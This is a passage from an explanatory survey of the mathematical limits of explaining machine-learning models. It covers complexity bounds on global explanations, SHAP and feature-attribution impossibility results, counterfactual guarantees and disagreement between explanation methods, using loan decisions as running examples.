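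Suppose a lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications, and a lending rule gives a yes or no to each. A table of 1,048,576 bits can therefore describe any rule, and there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most k bits, and each computes at most one rule, so programs at least ten bits shorter than the table can compute fewer than one rule in 512. A page of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each holds 24,000 bits, so the table would fill about 44 pages, and hardly any rule has a much shorter exact description. Writing in English doesn't help, because there are still at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different pages, and each can describe at most one rule exactly.

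However, lenders don't pick rules at random. If the lender in the earlier example also recorded 17 facts that it never used, one line would still describe its rule. Even a neural network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has only 3,651 adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 58,416 bits, which would fit on two and a half pages. Nobody could learn much from reading those pages, so a short description isn't necessarily readable.

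### A simpler rule must differ somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to study global explanations. Rao defines an explanation as a decision function that approximates the model, and it counts as interpretable if its complexity is below some threshold. The complexity gap theorem shows that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the short program for the explanation would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple.

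This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the error it guarantees is very small. An explanation that is wrong about one of the 1,048,576 possible applicants is right about 99.9999 percent of them. Rao also shows that the largest error is at least the smallest possible difference between two distinct outputs. For yes-or-no decisions, this bound again guarantees only one wrong decision.

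Rao makes a stronger claim about rules chosen at random, arguing that an explanation must be nearly as long as the full table or be wrong in at least a quarter of cases. This is false as stated. An explanation could list the decisions for 60 percent of applicants and predict approval for the rest, and it would be wrong about roughly half of the remaining 40 percent, or 20 percent of all applicants. The proof does work for explanations of up to about 18 percent of the table's length, which is about 189,000 bits for 20 facts. The same calculation shows that, for almost every random rule, no single-page explanation (24,000 bits) gets more than about 59 percent of the decisions right.

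For numerical scores, Rao considers functions whose output changes at a limited rate as the facts change. A grid that divides up the range of possible applicants and records one score per cell can approximate such a function. Suppose each fact runs from 0 to 1 and two applicants' scores never differ by more than the distance between the applicants. Keeping every error within 0.1 then takes 64 cells for two facts and about a trillion for ten. Far fewer cells are enough if real applicants occupy only a small part of this range, for instance because income, rent and savings tend to rise together.

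The grid gives an upper bound on how long an explanation needs to be, but a much shorter one may exist. For example, a weighted sum of ten facts also changes at a limited rate, and its ten weights describe it completely. Rao also claims a lower bound for every function of this kind, but it can't hold for all of them. A score that is the same for everyone is such a function, and a single number describes it. A correct bound would apply only to the most irregular functions.

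### Why local explanations can be shorter

Rao proves that the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate in the neighborhood of one applicant as the best global one, because any global explanation also works there. The local explanation can also be much shorter. The lender in the earlier example requires sufficient income and either low debt or long employment. Among applicants with low debt, the rule reduces to "approve if income is sufficient". Similarly, a decision tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endpoints, but each decision follows one path with at most ten conditions.

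Rao claims more generally that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighborhood's size. The proof is sound for neighborhoods so small that one score is accurate enough for everyone in them. For larger ones, Rao assumes a program that returns the right score for each part of the neighborhood without storing the scores, but gives no reason why such a program should be short.

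### Does regulation face a trilemma?

Rao uses the complexity gap to derive a regulatory impossibility theorem, which states that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. Regulators would have to limit the complexity of models, accept some error and set standards for it, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

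The proof assumes that an unrestricted model can be more complex than anything a person can grasp. Any explanation that people can grasp then contains an error, but the error may be negligible. Suppose a lender records 40 yes-or-no facts about each applicant and follows a simple rule, except that when 20 particular facts are all "yes", it looks up the other 20 in a randomly filled table of decisions. Describing this rule in full takes about a million bits. If all combinations of facts are equally common, the exception affects one applicant in 1,048,576, so an explanation that leaves it out is almost always right.

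More capable systems also don't have to be more complex in Kolmogorov's sense. A short program can play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, although it would take far too long to run. The trilemma therefore describes a risk for some complex models, and it conflicts with a law only if the law requires a nearly error-free explanation of the whole model.

### A conflict between four conditions

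Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider the model's performance. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold: the model operates in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They define a completely faithful explanation as a text from which a fixed program can compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. This definition covers language models, which choose their outputs partly at random.

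They measure performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the correct output. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. Lower is better, and a model that is certain of the correct output scores 0 bits. With all lengths in bits, their inequality is:

E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

Here X is the input, Y is the correct output, and E is the average over the cases the model handles. Q(Y|X) is the probability the model gives to the correct output, and ℓ is the length of the explanation for that input. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model. In words, the average log-perplexity plus the average explanation length, with a small correction, cannot be less than the average complexity of the correct outputs,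 up to a constant.

The proof uses the explanation to build a program that produces the correct output. A completely faithful explanation makes it possible to compute the probability of every output. A standard coding method can then give each output a code word whose length is close to the negative logarithm of its probability, so likely outputs get short code words. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder together form the program, which cannot be shorter than the shortest program that produces the same output. The logarithm of ℓ in the inequality accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code word begins.

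Two tasks involving 1,000 coin flips illustrate the inequality. If the task is to predict new flips, the best model gives each sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its log-perplexity is 1,000 bits. "Each flip is fifty-fifty" is a short and completely faithful explanation of that model. If the task is to reproduce a particular record of past flips, a model that does so with certainty has a log-perplexity of 0. A completely faithful explanation of this model needs about 1,000 bits, because it has to contain the record. Brevity and faithfulness conflict when a model succeeds by storing a large amount of irregular information.

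Suzuki and Wang use the length of an explanation instead of trying to define interpretability, because nobody can interpret a text that is too long to read. At 238 words a minute, a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. The weights of a language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, take up 16 billion bits, or four years of reading. A long explanation may be easy to understand if it is regular, like the text that repeats "01", but then it also has a short version, and the inequality would apply to that version.

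They conclude that, in most applications, people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behavior that matter for the application. They also recommend designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. Someone who accepts worse performance can keep complete faithfulness by using a simpler model.

Nobody can compute the complexity of a real environment, so it is uncertain how strongly the inequality limits explanations in practice. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there would be no conflict if a short program could do the task well. They consider such a program unlikely for language, since programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived, but they call this view a hypothesis.

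The right-hand side is also never much larger than the output, because a program can contain the text it prints. If a chatbot gives one-page answers, applying the inequality to one answer at a time never implies that an explanation must be much longer than a page. Showing that a global explanation must be long requires treating the answers to many questions as a single long output. If a model correctly answers a million questions whose answers follow no common pattern, a complete account of it must contain those answers in some form.

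### Approximation by small trees

A global explanation that is allowed some error can be much shorter. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a decision tree with few levels can approximate a complicated yes-or-no function. They fix a set of simple questions that the tree may ask and let the population of cases vary. For sets of questions that are simple in a technical sense (finite VC dimension), they prove that exactly one of three things is true:

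- For some population, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the function.
- Trees can get as close as desired for every population, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits how many levels they need.
- There is a fixed number of levels that is enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

They illustrate this with a function that outputs yes inside a circle and no outside it. If the tree can only test whether a point lies to the left or right of a vertical line, it treats points directly above one another the same, so it cannot approximate the circle. If it can test against any straight line, it can approximate the circle as closely as desired, but it needs more and more levels as more of the population lies near the edge. If no cases fall within a narrow band around the edge, a polygon whose sides lie within the band separates the two groups perfectly, and the number of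 levels needed depends only on the band's width.

The theorem rules out, as a general pattern, a gradual trade-off in which each gain in accuracy requires a few more levels. If trees of some fixed depth can do better than chance by a fixed margin on every population, a majority vote among a fixed number of them can reach any accuracy, and one larger tree can compute the vote. The best tree may still change with the population, so a lender whose applicants change might need a new explanation even if its model stays the same.

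The fixed number of levels may also be too large to be useful. Every rule about 20 yes-or-no facts falls into the third category, because a tree can test all 20 facts. Such a tree has 20 levels but may have 1,048,576 endpoints, as many as the table has entries. Bressan and colleagues prove that suitable trees exist, but not that anyone can find them efficiently.

### What remains possible for a single decision

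None of these theorems prevents a lender from giving a short and exact reason for a single refusal. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with insufficient income and decides every other application by looking up 20 yes-or-no facts about the applicant in a randomly filled table. Describing this rule completely takes about a million bits. But for an applicant with insufficient income, "your income is insufficient" is a sufficient reason for the refusal, whatever the table contains.

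An applicant refused by the table would get a less useful answer. A sufficient reason that leaves four of the 20 facts open must guarantee a refusal for all 16 combinations of those four. Random tables rarely contain such a pattern, so for at least 85 percent of these applicants, on average, every sufficient reason includes at least 17 facts. The list would fit on one page, but it would hardly help the applicant understand the decision.

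Suzuki and Wang's inequality has little bearing on a single loan decision, because the correct output is "approve" or "refuse" and a program of constant length can print either word. Even a list of 1,000 decisions has a complexity of at most about 1,000 bits, which corresponds to an explanation of about 125 characters at 8 bits each. For one refused application, "the probability of approval is 0" meets their definition of complete faithfulness, although it only repeats the refusal.

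An incomplete reason such as "your income is insufficient" can still be true, although Suzuki and Wang describe partial explanations as unfaithful. Their result supports giving up on complete explanations for some models, but it doesn't justify giving applicants inaccurate ones.

### Idealization or rationalization?

People who want to understand a complex model as a whole usually have to rely on a partly wrong account. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) examines the objection that such accounts are mere rationalizations. A tool such as LIME builds a second model that works differently from the original and sometimes gives different outputs. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, argue that the reasons such a tool gives may not be the actual reasons for the decision, and that people are left with "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand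 the model better.

Fleisher accepts that these tools are imperfect copies, and adds that a readable model with exactly the same outputs would make the original unnecessary. But scientists learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. A more complicated equation accounts for both and is accurate in more situations, but the simple law still describes a real pattern. Biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. Fleisher holds that a person understands something if they accept an explanation of it and can use the information about causes that it contains. Leaving out complications can make that information easier to use.

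The comparison with physics is weaker in one respect, because physicists know when the ideal gas law fails, whereas someone who receives a list of LIME weights usually cannot tell how far they apply. In the three-fact lending example, "applicants with sufficient income get a loan" is correct for seven of the eight possible applicants, and people can learn from it what the lender cares about most. But it misleads the eighth, who needs an explanation because the lender refused them a loan despite sufficient income, due to their high debt and short employment record.

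An explanation can also predict a decision correctly but give the wrong reason for it. The refused borrower from the earlier example had insufficient income, low debt and a short employment record. "The lender refuses people with short employment" correctly predicts this refusal, but the lender would have refused the borrower even with a long employment record. Critics would call this explanation a rationalization, and Fleisher does not defend it. If a lender tells applicants it refused them because of low income, Fleisher requires that to be the actual reason. High average accuracy cannot establish this for a particular applicant, so the lender has to test the stated reason on the model itself.

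## What do feature scores and counterfactuals reveal about a complex model?

For the refused borrower in the three-fact lending example, low income is the only sufficient reason for the refusal, yet SHAP also gives employment a score of −1/24 and debt a score of +1/12. A borrower who reads the scores as a list of what counted for and against them would wrongly conclude that a longer employment record would have helped.

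In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) argue that this is a general defect of SHAP. They call a fact relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. A minimal set of changes that would alter the decision also never involves changing an irrelevant fact.

In their example, a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model always predicts one for honors students. It predicts none for other students, except those in the arts, for whom it predicts four if they come from a non-urban household and seven if they come from an urban one. For an honors student from an urban household who studies science, the model predicts one activity, and only honors status matters for that prediction. But the SHAP scores are 0 for honors status, +1/12 for the urban household and −1/2 for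 science.

Honors status scores zero because its contributions cancel out. Once the field of study is fixed, fixing honors status raises the average prediction from 1/2 to 1. Before the field is fixed, it lowers the average, because the high predictions for arts students without honors had pulled the average up. If the model predicted two and three activities for those students instead of four and seven, honors status would get the largest score, although no prediction for an honors student or a science student would have changed. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also criticizes this cancellation and adds that it is unclear what quantity a local Shapley score measures.

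*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that an irrelevant fact can also outrank a relevant one. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no facts and found that in more than 99 percent of them, an irrelevant fact gets a non-zero score in at least one case. None of these functions shows the complete reversal of the college example, in which the relevant fact scores zero and all the irrelevant ones do not. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a reversal in a continuous model whose output changes at a limited rate, so reversals are not limited to models that jump between a few values.

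### The case for SHAP

Defenders of SHAP usually start with its mathematical properties. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists four that only the Shapley formula satisfies together, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a similar result for the conditions that Lundberg and Lee chose. Under one of the four, a feature that never adds anything gets a score of zero. Employment would score zero if the lender's rule ignored it, but the rule uses it to decide the outcome for applicants with sufficient income and high debt.

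That last claim depends on how SHAP averages over the facts it does not hold fixed. People with long employment tend to earn more, so if SHAP averaged only over applicants with the same employment record, employment could get a score even when the rule ignores it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) argues that the other facts should vary as they do in the whole population. This removes scores for facts that the model never uses, but not for facts that it uses only for other people.

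Another defense treats the scores as a summary of the model. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) connects them to older statistical methods that split a function into parts, each depending on a single fact, a pair of facts or a larger group. The Shapley formula divides each joint part equally among the facts involved. On this view, the −1/24 is employment's share of a joint effect and is not meant to show that employment influenced this particular refusal.

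Létoffé and colleagues quote a passage that credits SHAP with "significant discoveries in science, engineering, and business". They reply that popularity does not establish rigor and that the conclusions drawn from SHAP should be reassessed. SHAP may be useful in research even if its scores are often misleading, because scientists can test a discovery by other means, but a loan applicant rarely has another way to check. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the counterexamples are small and artificial by arguing that there are a great many of them and that the same problems occur in publicly available classifiers.

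The two sides disagree less than the titles of these papers suggest. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics blame the quantity SHAP divides up, the average output, rather than the Shapley formula. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if the facts in S are a sufficient reason for the decision and 0 otherwise. The refused borrower's income then scores 1 and the other facts score 0. For the applicant who failed all three of the lender's conditions, income scores 2/3, while debt and employment, which are a sufficient reason only together, score 1/6 each.

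Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five facts as ranked by SHAP and by nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking), the average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 on census data about income, and about 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially unrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. The low figures show that the choice of v matters a great deal, but they don't show which ranking is more useful. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficient reasons only against a sample of cases, so its scores aren't guaranteed to hold beyond that sample.

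### Can a score predict the effect of a change?

People often use feature scores to predict what a model would do if a fact changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it isn't safe to infer from a positive score for income that more income is likely to help, or from a score of zero that income doesn't matter. The paper cites a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

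The theorem covers every scoring method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a reference population, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use a single fact, each fact's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients scores a fact by averaging the model's gradient for that fact along a straight line from a baseline case to the actual case, then multiplying that average by the difference in the fact between the two cases.

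The recipient of the scores has to choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in one fact, for example that it rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the recipient keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that they switch to the second when that is true. Both refer to the model on which the recipient does worst. Under two assumptions, the theorem shows that for any way of interpreting the scores:

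specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1/2, so they already reach this limit.

The first assumption is that the fact can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's own, and that some of the baseline population lies outside the range of changes in question. One person with a sufficiently different income is enough. The second is that the model class is rich enough to contain functions that behave as either hypothesis says near the applicant and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions, but linear models cannot, and most scoring methods give the right answer for linear models.

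The proof constructs two models that have the same scores but respond to the change in opposite ways. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000, and the applicant earns £50,000. Under model 1, the chance of approval rises steadily from 0 at no income to 60 percent at £60,000, then falls steadily to 0 at £100,000. Model 2 is the mirror image, with its peak at £40,000. Both models give this applicant a 50 percent chance and average 30 percent over the population, so completeness gives income a score of +20 percentage points in both. An extra £5,000 would raise the applicant's chance under model 1 and lower it under model 2.

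No interpretation of the score can tell these models apart. If a recipient who sees +20 switches to the second hypothesis with probability r, specificity is at most 1 − r and sensitivity at most r, which gives the inequality. Mirror images work only for an applicant in the middle of the range. For anyone else, Bilodeau and colleagues bend the function outside the range of changes until its average has the value they need. If the model uses other facts too, linearity lets them reduce the problem to a single fact. (They allow outputs of any size. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far bending can shift the average, but the example above respects that limit.)

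Conversely, two models can behave identically near the applicant and have different scores. Both failures arise because complete methods compare the applicant with people whose values may be very different. The gradient depends only on the model's behavior at the applicant's own values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes in a fact.

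Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the scores mislead in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve centered on 0. For a case at x = 1 and a baseline where xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and half of the models.

The researchers also tested neural networks trained in the ordinary way. They used five datasets of tables, covering credit approval, the origin of wines, chess outcomes, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone (a shellfish), and three of images, showing handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 cases per network. One task was to say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, which someone seeking recourse would want to know. The other was to identify features to which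 the output was unusually sensitive, which could help reveal a model's reliance on something it should ignore. To find the right answers, the researchers changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and ran the network on the results.

| Method | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Near random guessing in almost all tests | Near random guessing |
| Integrated Gradients | Mostly near random guessing; results depend on the baseline | Near random guessing |
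| Gradient, its smoothed version SmoothGrad, and LIME | Much better than guessing on some tasks, no better on others | Near random guessing |

The tests used the usual interpretation of the scores, in which a large positive score means that increasing the feature would help and a score near zero means that the output would hardly change. The networks also came from standard training, so the failure is not limited to models invented for a proof. A different interpretation might still do better on a particular dataset.

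### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model enough times to answer it, rather than relying on feature scores.

Checking whether a fact could change the output by a given amount takes few runs of the model if only one fact is involved and the output changes at a limited rate. Suppose both are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the output never changes by more than the fact does. An auditor wants to know whether raising the fact by up to 0.05 could change the output by 0.01. Five runs at intervals of 0.01 can rule this out. If all five outputs equal the original, no value in between can change the output by more than 0.005.

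The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of facts that may change together. For ten facts and the same margins, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random runs detect a sensitive model more than 90 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A lender could do this quickly for most scoring models, but an applicant usually can't run the model. The auditor also has to know the limit on how fast the output can change. Otherwise, the auditor can't rule out that the output jumps and returns between two tested inputs.

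### When an explanation rules something out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether scores can answer a particular question, while Günther and colleagues (first posted in 2025, revised in November 2026) ask whether an explanation narrows the model's possible behavior at all. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of further cases, it can rule out some pattern of outputs that was still possible given the applicant's own output.

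A numerical example illustrates the proof about straight lines and tiny wiggles. Suppose an applicant with an income of £50,000 gets a score of 0.5 and learns that the gradient is +0.01 per £1,000. If the function is a straight line, someone with £60,000 must get 0.6. Now suppose the function may depart from a line by up to 0.001. It could then fall from 0.5 at £50,000 to 0.4 at £60,000, with a tiny wiggle within a penny of £50,000 that makes the slope at that point exactly +0.01. This function matches the applicant's score and gradient but still gives 0.4 at £60,000. The same method works for any other pattern of outputs.

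This also explains why the gradient can be reliable in the setting Bilodeau and colleagues study but uninformative here. The gradient describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, but the recipient doesn't know how small those changes must be if nothing limits how quickly the gradient can vary.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even with a limit on its slope; any polynomial | The slope and its rate of change are limited; or the polynomial's degree and coefficients are |
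| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth; a sum of such trees with one fact each | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | The model is a tree, even of unknown depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth; any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth; or the output changes at a limited rate and the recipient learns the counterfactual's score |
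| Nearest counterfactual | – | The model is any tree or any continuous function |

The result holds for SHAP, even though SHAP uses the model's outputs across the whole population, because an applicant's scores depend only on the overall average and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the facts are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such a case. A deep enough tree can put each sampled person in a separate tiny box, give them any output, and adjust the overall average through its outputs elsewhere. A tree of limited depth has a limited number of boxes, so it can't do this once the sample is large enough.

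SHAP fails this test even for additive models, which are the strongest case for using it. The output of an additive model is the sum of one function per fact, and SHAP recovers exactly what each function contributes, relative to its average. But if the function for income can be arbitrarily jagged, its value at £50,001 can't be inferred from its value at £50,000. The proof doesn't apply if all facts fall into a fixed number of brackets. SHAP is then generally informative, which fits the three-fact lending example, where the scores identified the rule completely. An exception is when facts are correlated. If two facts are always equal, SHAP still runs the model on combinations where they differ, and the scores can be almost anything, depending on how the model treats those imaginary applicants.

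Two of the explanations in the table need no limit on the model's complexity, because each describes the model's decisions across a whole region. If no change smaller than the counterfactual would reverse the decision, everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the same decision as the applicant. If an anchor has precision 1, everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. These explanations are closely related to the smallest change and the sufficient reason, which are hard to compute or check for neural networks. In practice, counterfactual tools search for a nearby case with a different outcome but don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

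Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative in this sense, so is any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as they don't overlap). An auditor who gathers SHAP scores for a thousand borrowers still cannot rule out with certainty any pattern among the other borrowers.

Certainty is a demanding standard that excludes useful information, as anchors show. Suppose an anchor with a precision of 95 percent predicts refusal for applicants with a low credit rating. By this standard, the anchor is uninformative about a deep tree, because all 20 people with low ratings in a sample could be exceptions. The probability of that is 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶, and most people would say they had learned something from the anchor. A gradient or a counterfactual has no comparable probabilistic interpretation unless the recipient knows more about the model.

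### How much can hidden inputs reveal?

The explanations so far have been exact. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP based on sampling, have to estimate theirs by repeatedly replacing some of the facts with standard values and running the model. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats this as communication over a noisy line, where the explanation is the message and each run of the model delivers part of it.

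If k out of d facts matter, an explainer has to identify the right set of k facts. That takes H bits, where H is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets. If each run of the model supplies at most C bits on average, the explainer needs at least H/C runs. With 5 relevant facts out of 300, there are about 19.6 billion possible sets, so H is about 34 bits. At half a bit per run, the explainer would need at least 69 runs. If the number of runs stays below H/C as the problem grows, the probability of error approaches 1 for any method. Estimating a separate score for every fact takes more runs, and their number grows at least in proportion to the number of facts.

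In a simulation with 2 relevant facts out of 12, an exhaustive search began to succeed at close to the predicted number of runs. A method like LIME's needed more runs, and one like KernelSHAP's needed the most. Karakaya and Ercetin also tried to locate a face in a photograph of an astronaut, using a simple artificial model whose output depended only on the face. With 800 runs, scores for about 60 large regions located the face but scores for about 10,000 separate pixels did not, so a coarser explanation can be more accurate.

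The theorem assumes that the model's answers contain random noise, but an ordinary lending model always gives the same answer to the same application. Karakaya and Ercetin also count a model's departures from a weighted sum as noise, which they describe as a worst case that gives a lower bound on what a run can reveal. An impossibility result requires an upper bound, so their limit doesn't automatically apply to lending models. If a noiseless model is a weighted sum of 300 facts, 301 well-chosen runs reveal every weight exactly.

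### What would make an explanation informative?

Trained models are often simpler than the worst cases in these proofs. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that this is why gradients and LIME did better on tabular data than on images. But applicants can't see how simple a model is. Random forests are commonly used for tabular data, and their boundary between approval and refusal can be very irregular.

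*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers state what the recipient of an explanation may rely on. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Even if the bank's counterfactual is correct, it does not guarantee that having more than $14,000 would also be fine, or that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and her plan depends on both. It also does not guarantee that the advice applies to people like her, which she may assume as well.

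An explanation card adds three guarantees where they are true. Monotonicity means an applicant who goes further in the suggested direction will still be approved. Stability of the counterfactual means the approval holds for a stated range of values around those suggested. Stability around the input means similar applicants would also be refused, and the same change would help them.

The researchers made such a card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The advice stays valid if the applicant saves more or if their housing or other credits change, but only if they do not open a checking account. A new job might also change the result. An applicant would be unlikely to guess that opening a checking account could invalidate the advice, and the counterfactual alone does not show this.

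Such guarantees make the explanation informative because they fix the decision for a range of cases. In the three-fact lending example, the counterfactual "with sufficient income, you would have been approved" left 64 possible rules. Adding "whatever your employment record, as long as your debt stays low" leaves 32, and the borrower also learns to keep their debt low while their income grows. The explanation still doesn't show whether the refusal was right.

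The provider must first establish the guarantees. For a decision tree, it can read a range from the conditions on the path to approval. For a neural network, it needs a verifier, which is practical only for fairly small networks. If the model's decision boundary is very irregular, the guaranteed range may be so narrow that almost any change in the applicant's life would fall outside it. The card would then carry a warning not to rely on the advice.

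## Why do explanations of the same decision disagree?

A lender that explains the same refusal twice may give different reasons each time, and only some of this disagreement is avoidable. The lender may have used two explanation methods, or run one method again with different random numbers. The applicant's details may have changed slightly between explanations. Or the lender may have retrained its model and ended up with one that predicts just as well using a different rule.

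### Different methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all the interviewees thought scores from different methods were not comparable, so they didn't expect the numbers to match. They were bothered when methods picked out different top facts, ranked the top facts differently or gave the same fact opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

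The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top few facts in two explanations. The simplest is the share of these facts that appear in both explanations, and the stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of facts, either by rank correlation (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) or by the share of pairs of facts that both put in the same order.

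The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. One test used a neural network trained on records from COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Even with only seven facts per defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 facts per person. The researchers computed exact Shapley values for the COMPAS data and gave the other sampling methods enough samples for their results to settle, so random sampling was not the main cause of the disagreement.

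Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the fact's value, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 per £1,000 of income and by 0.05 per year of employment, and an applicant earns £30,000 and has worked for two years. Employment ranks first by slope, but income ranks first by slope times value, with 0.30 against 0.10. Both rankings describe the model exactly. The slope is the effect of one more unit, and the product is how much the fact adds to the score compared with an applicant who has no income and no employment.

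*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends investigating a disagreement before drawing any conclusion from it. The first step is to check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same facts, and the next is to compare how each method treats the facts it leaves out.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including all six in the comparison, fit a weighted sum to the model around the case. The methods differ in which altered cases they use and how they measure the error. Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any weighted sum can achieve over all possible cases. However well a sum fits one neighborhood, its largest error in some other neighborhood is at least d.

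The three-fact lending example requires sufficient income and either low debt or long employment. Here d is 1/3, so every weighted sum of the three facts differs from the correct output (0 or 1) by at least 1/3 for at least one of the eight possible applicants. The sum with all its weight on income fits the refused borrower's neighborhood exactly but is off by 1 for an applicant with sufficient income, high debt and short employment.

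The theorem holds because any weighted sum must have an error of at least d in some case, and some neighborhood includes that case. The theorem doesn't imply that two methods will conflict if they use the same neighborhood. If the model is itself a weighted sum, d is 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any error.

Han and colleagues use that exception to choose between methods, arguing that if the model is a weighted sum, the explanation should return its weights. For continuous facts, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass this test, while LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients return weights multiplied by values. For yes-or-no facts, they recommend LIME or KernelSHAP. The test is better suited to people who want to know the effect of a change than to people who want to know what made up the score. Experiments can't settle the choice either. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients were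 best at identifying supposedly unimportant facts when the researchers replaced those facts with zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad were best when they added random noise instead.

People seem to choose between conflicting explanations by reputation and intuition. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 participants, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations from different methods and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of disagreements and gradient times value in 7 percent. They often cited a method's theory or publication date, or whether the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five didn't know what to do, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. Relying on intuition is particularly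 risky when people are looking for faults in a model, because an explanation that reveals a fault may well look wrong.

### The same method, run again

When SHAP leaves out a fact about a person, it has to fill in a value, and common versions take that value from a random sample of other people's records. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated this step five times with 100 records each, keeping the model and the applicant the same. In their example, a model refuses Alice a loan with high confidence. One run lists credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three facts, while another lists savings, checking account and credit history.

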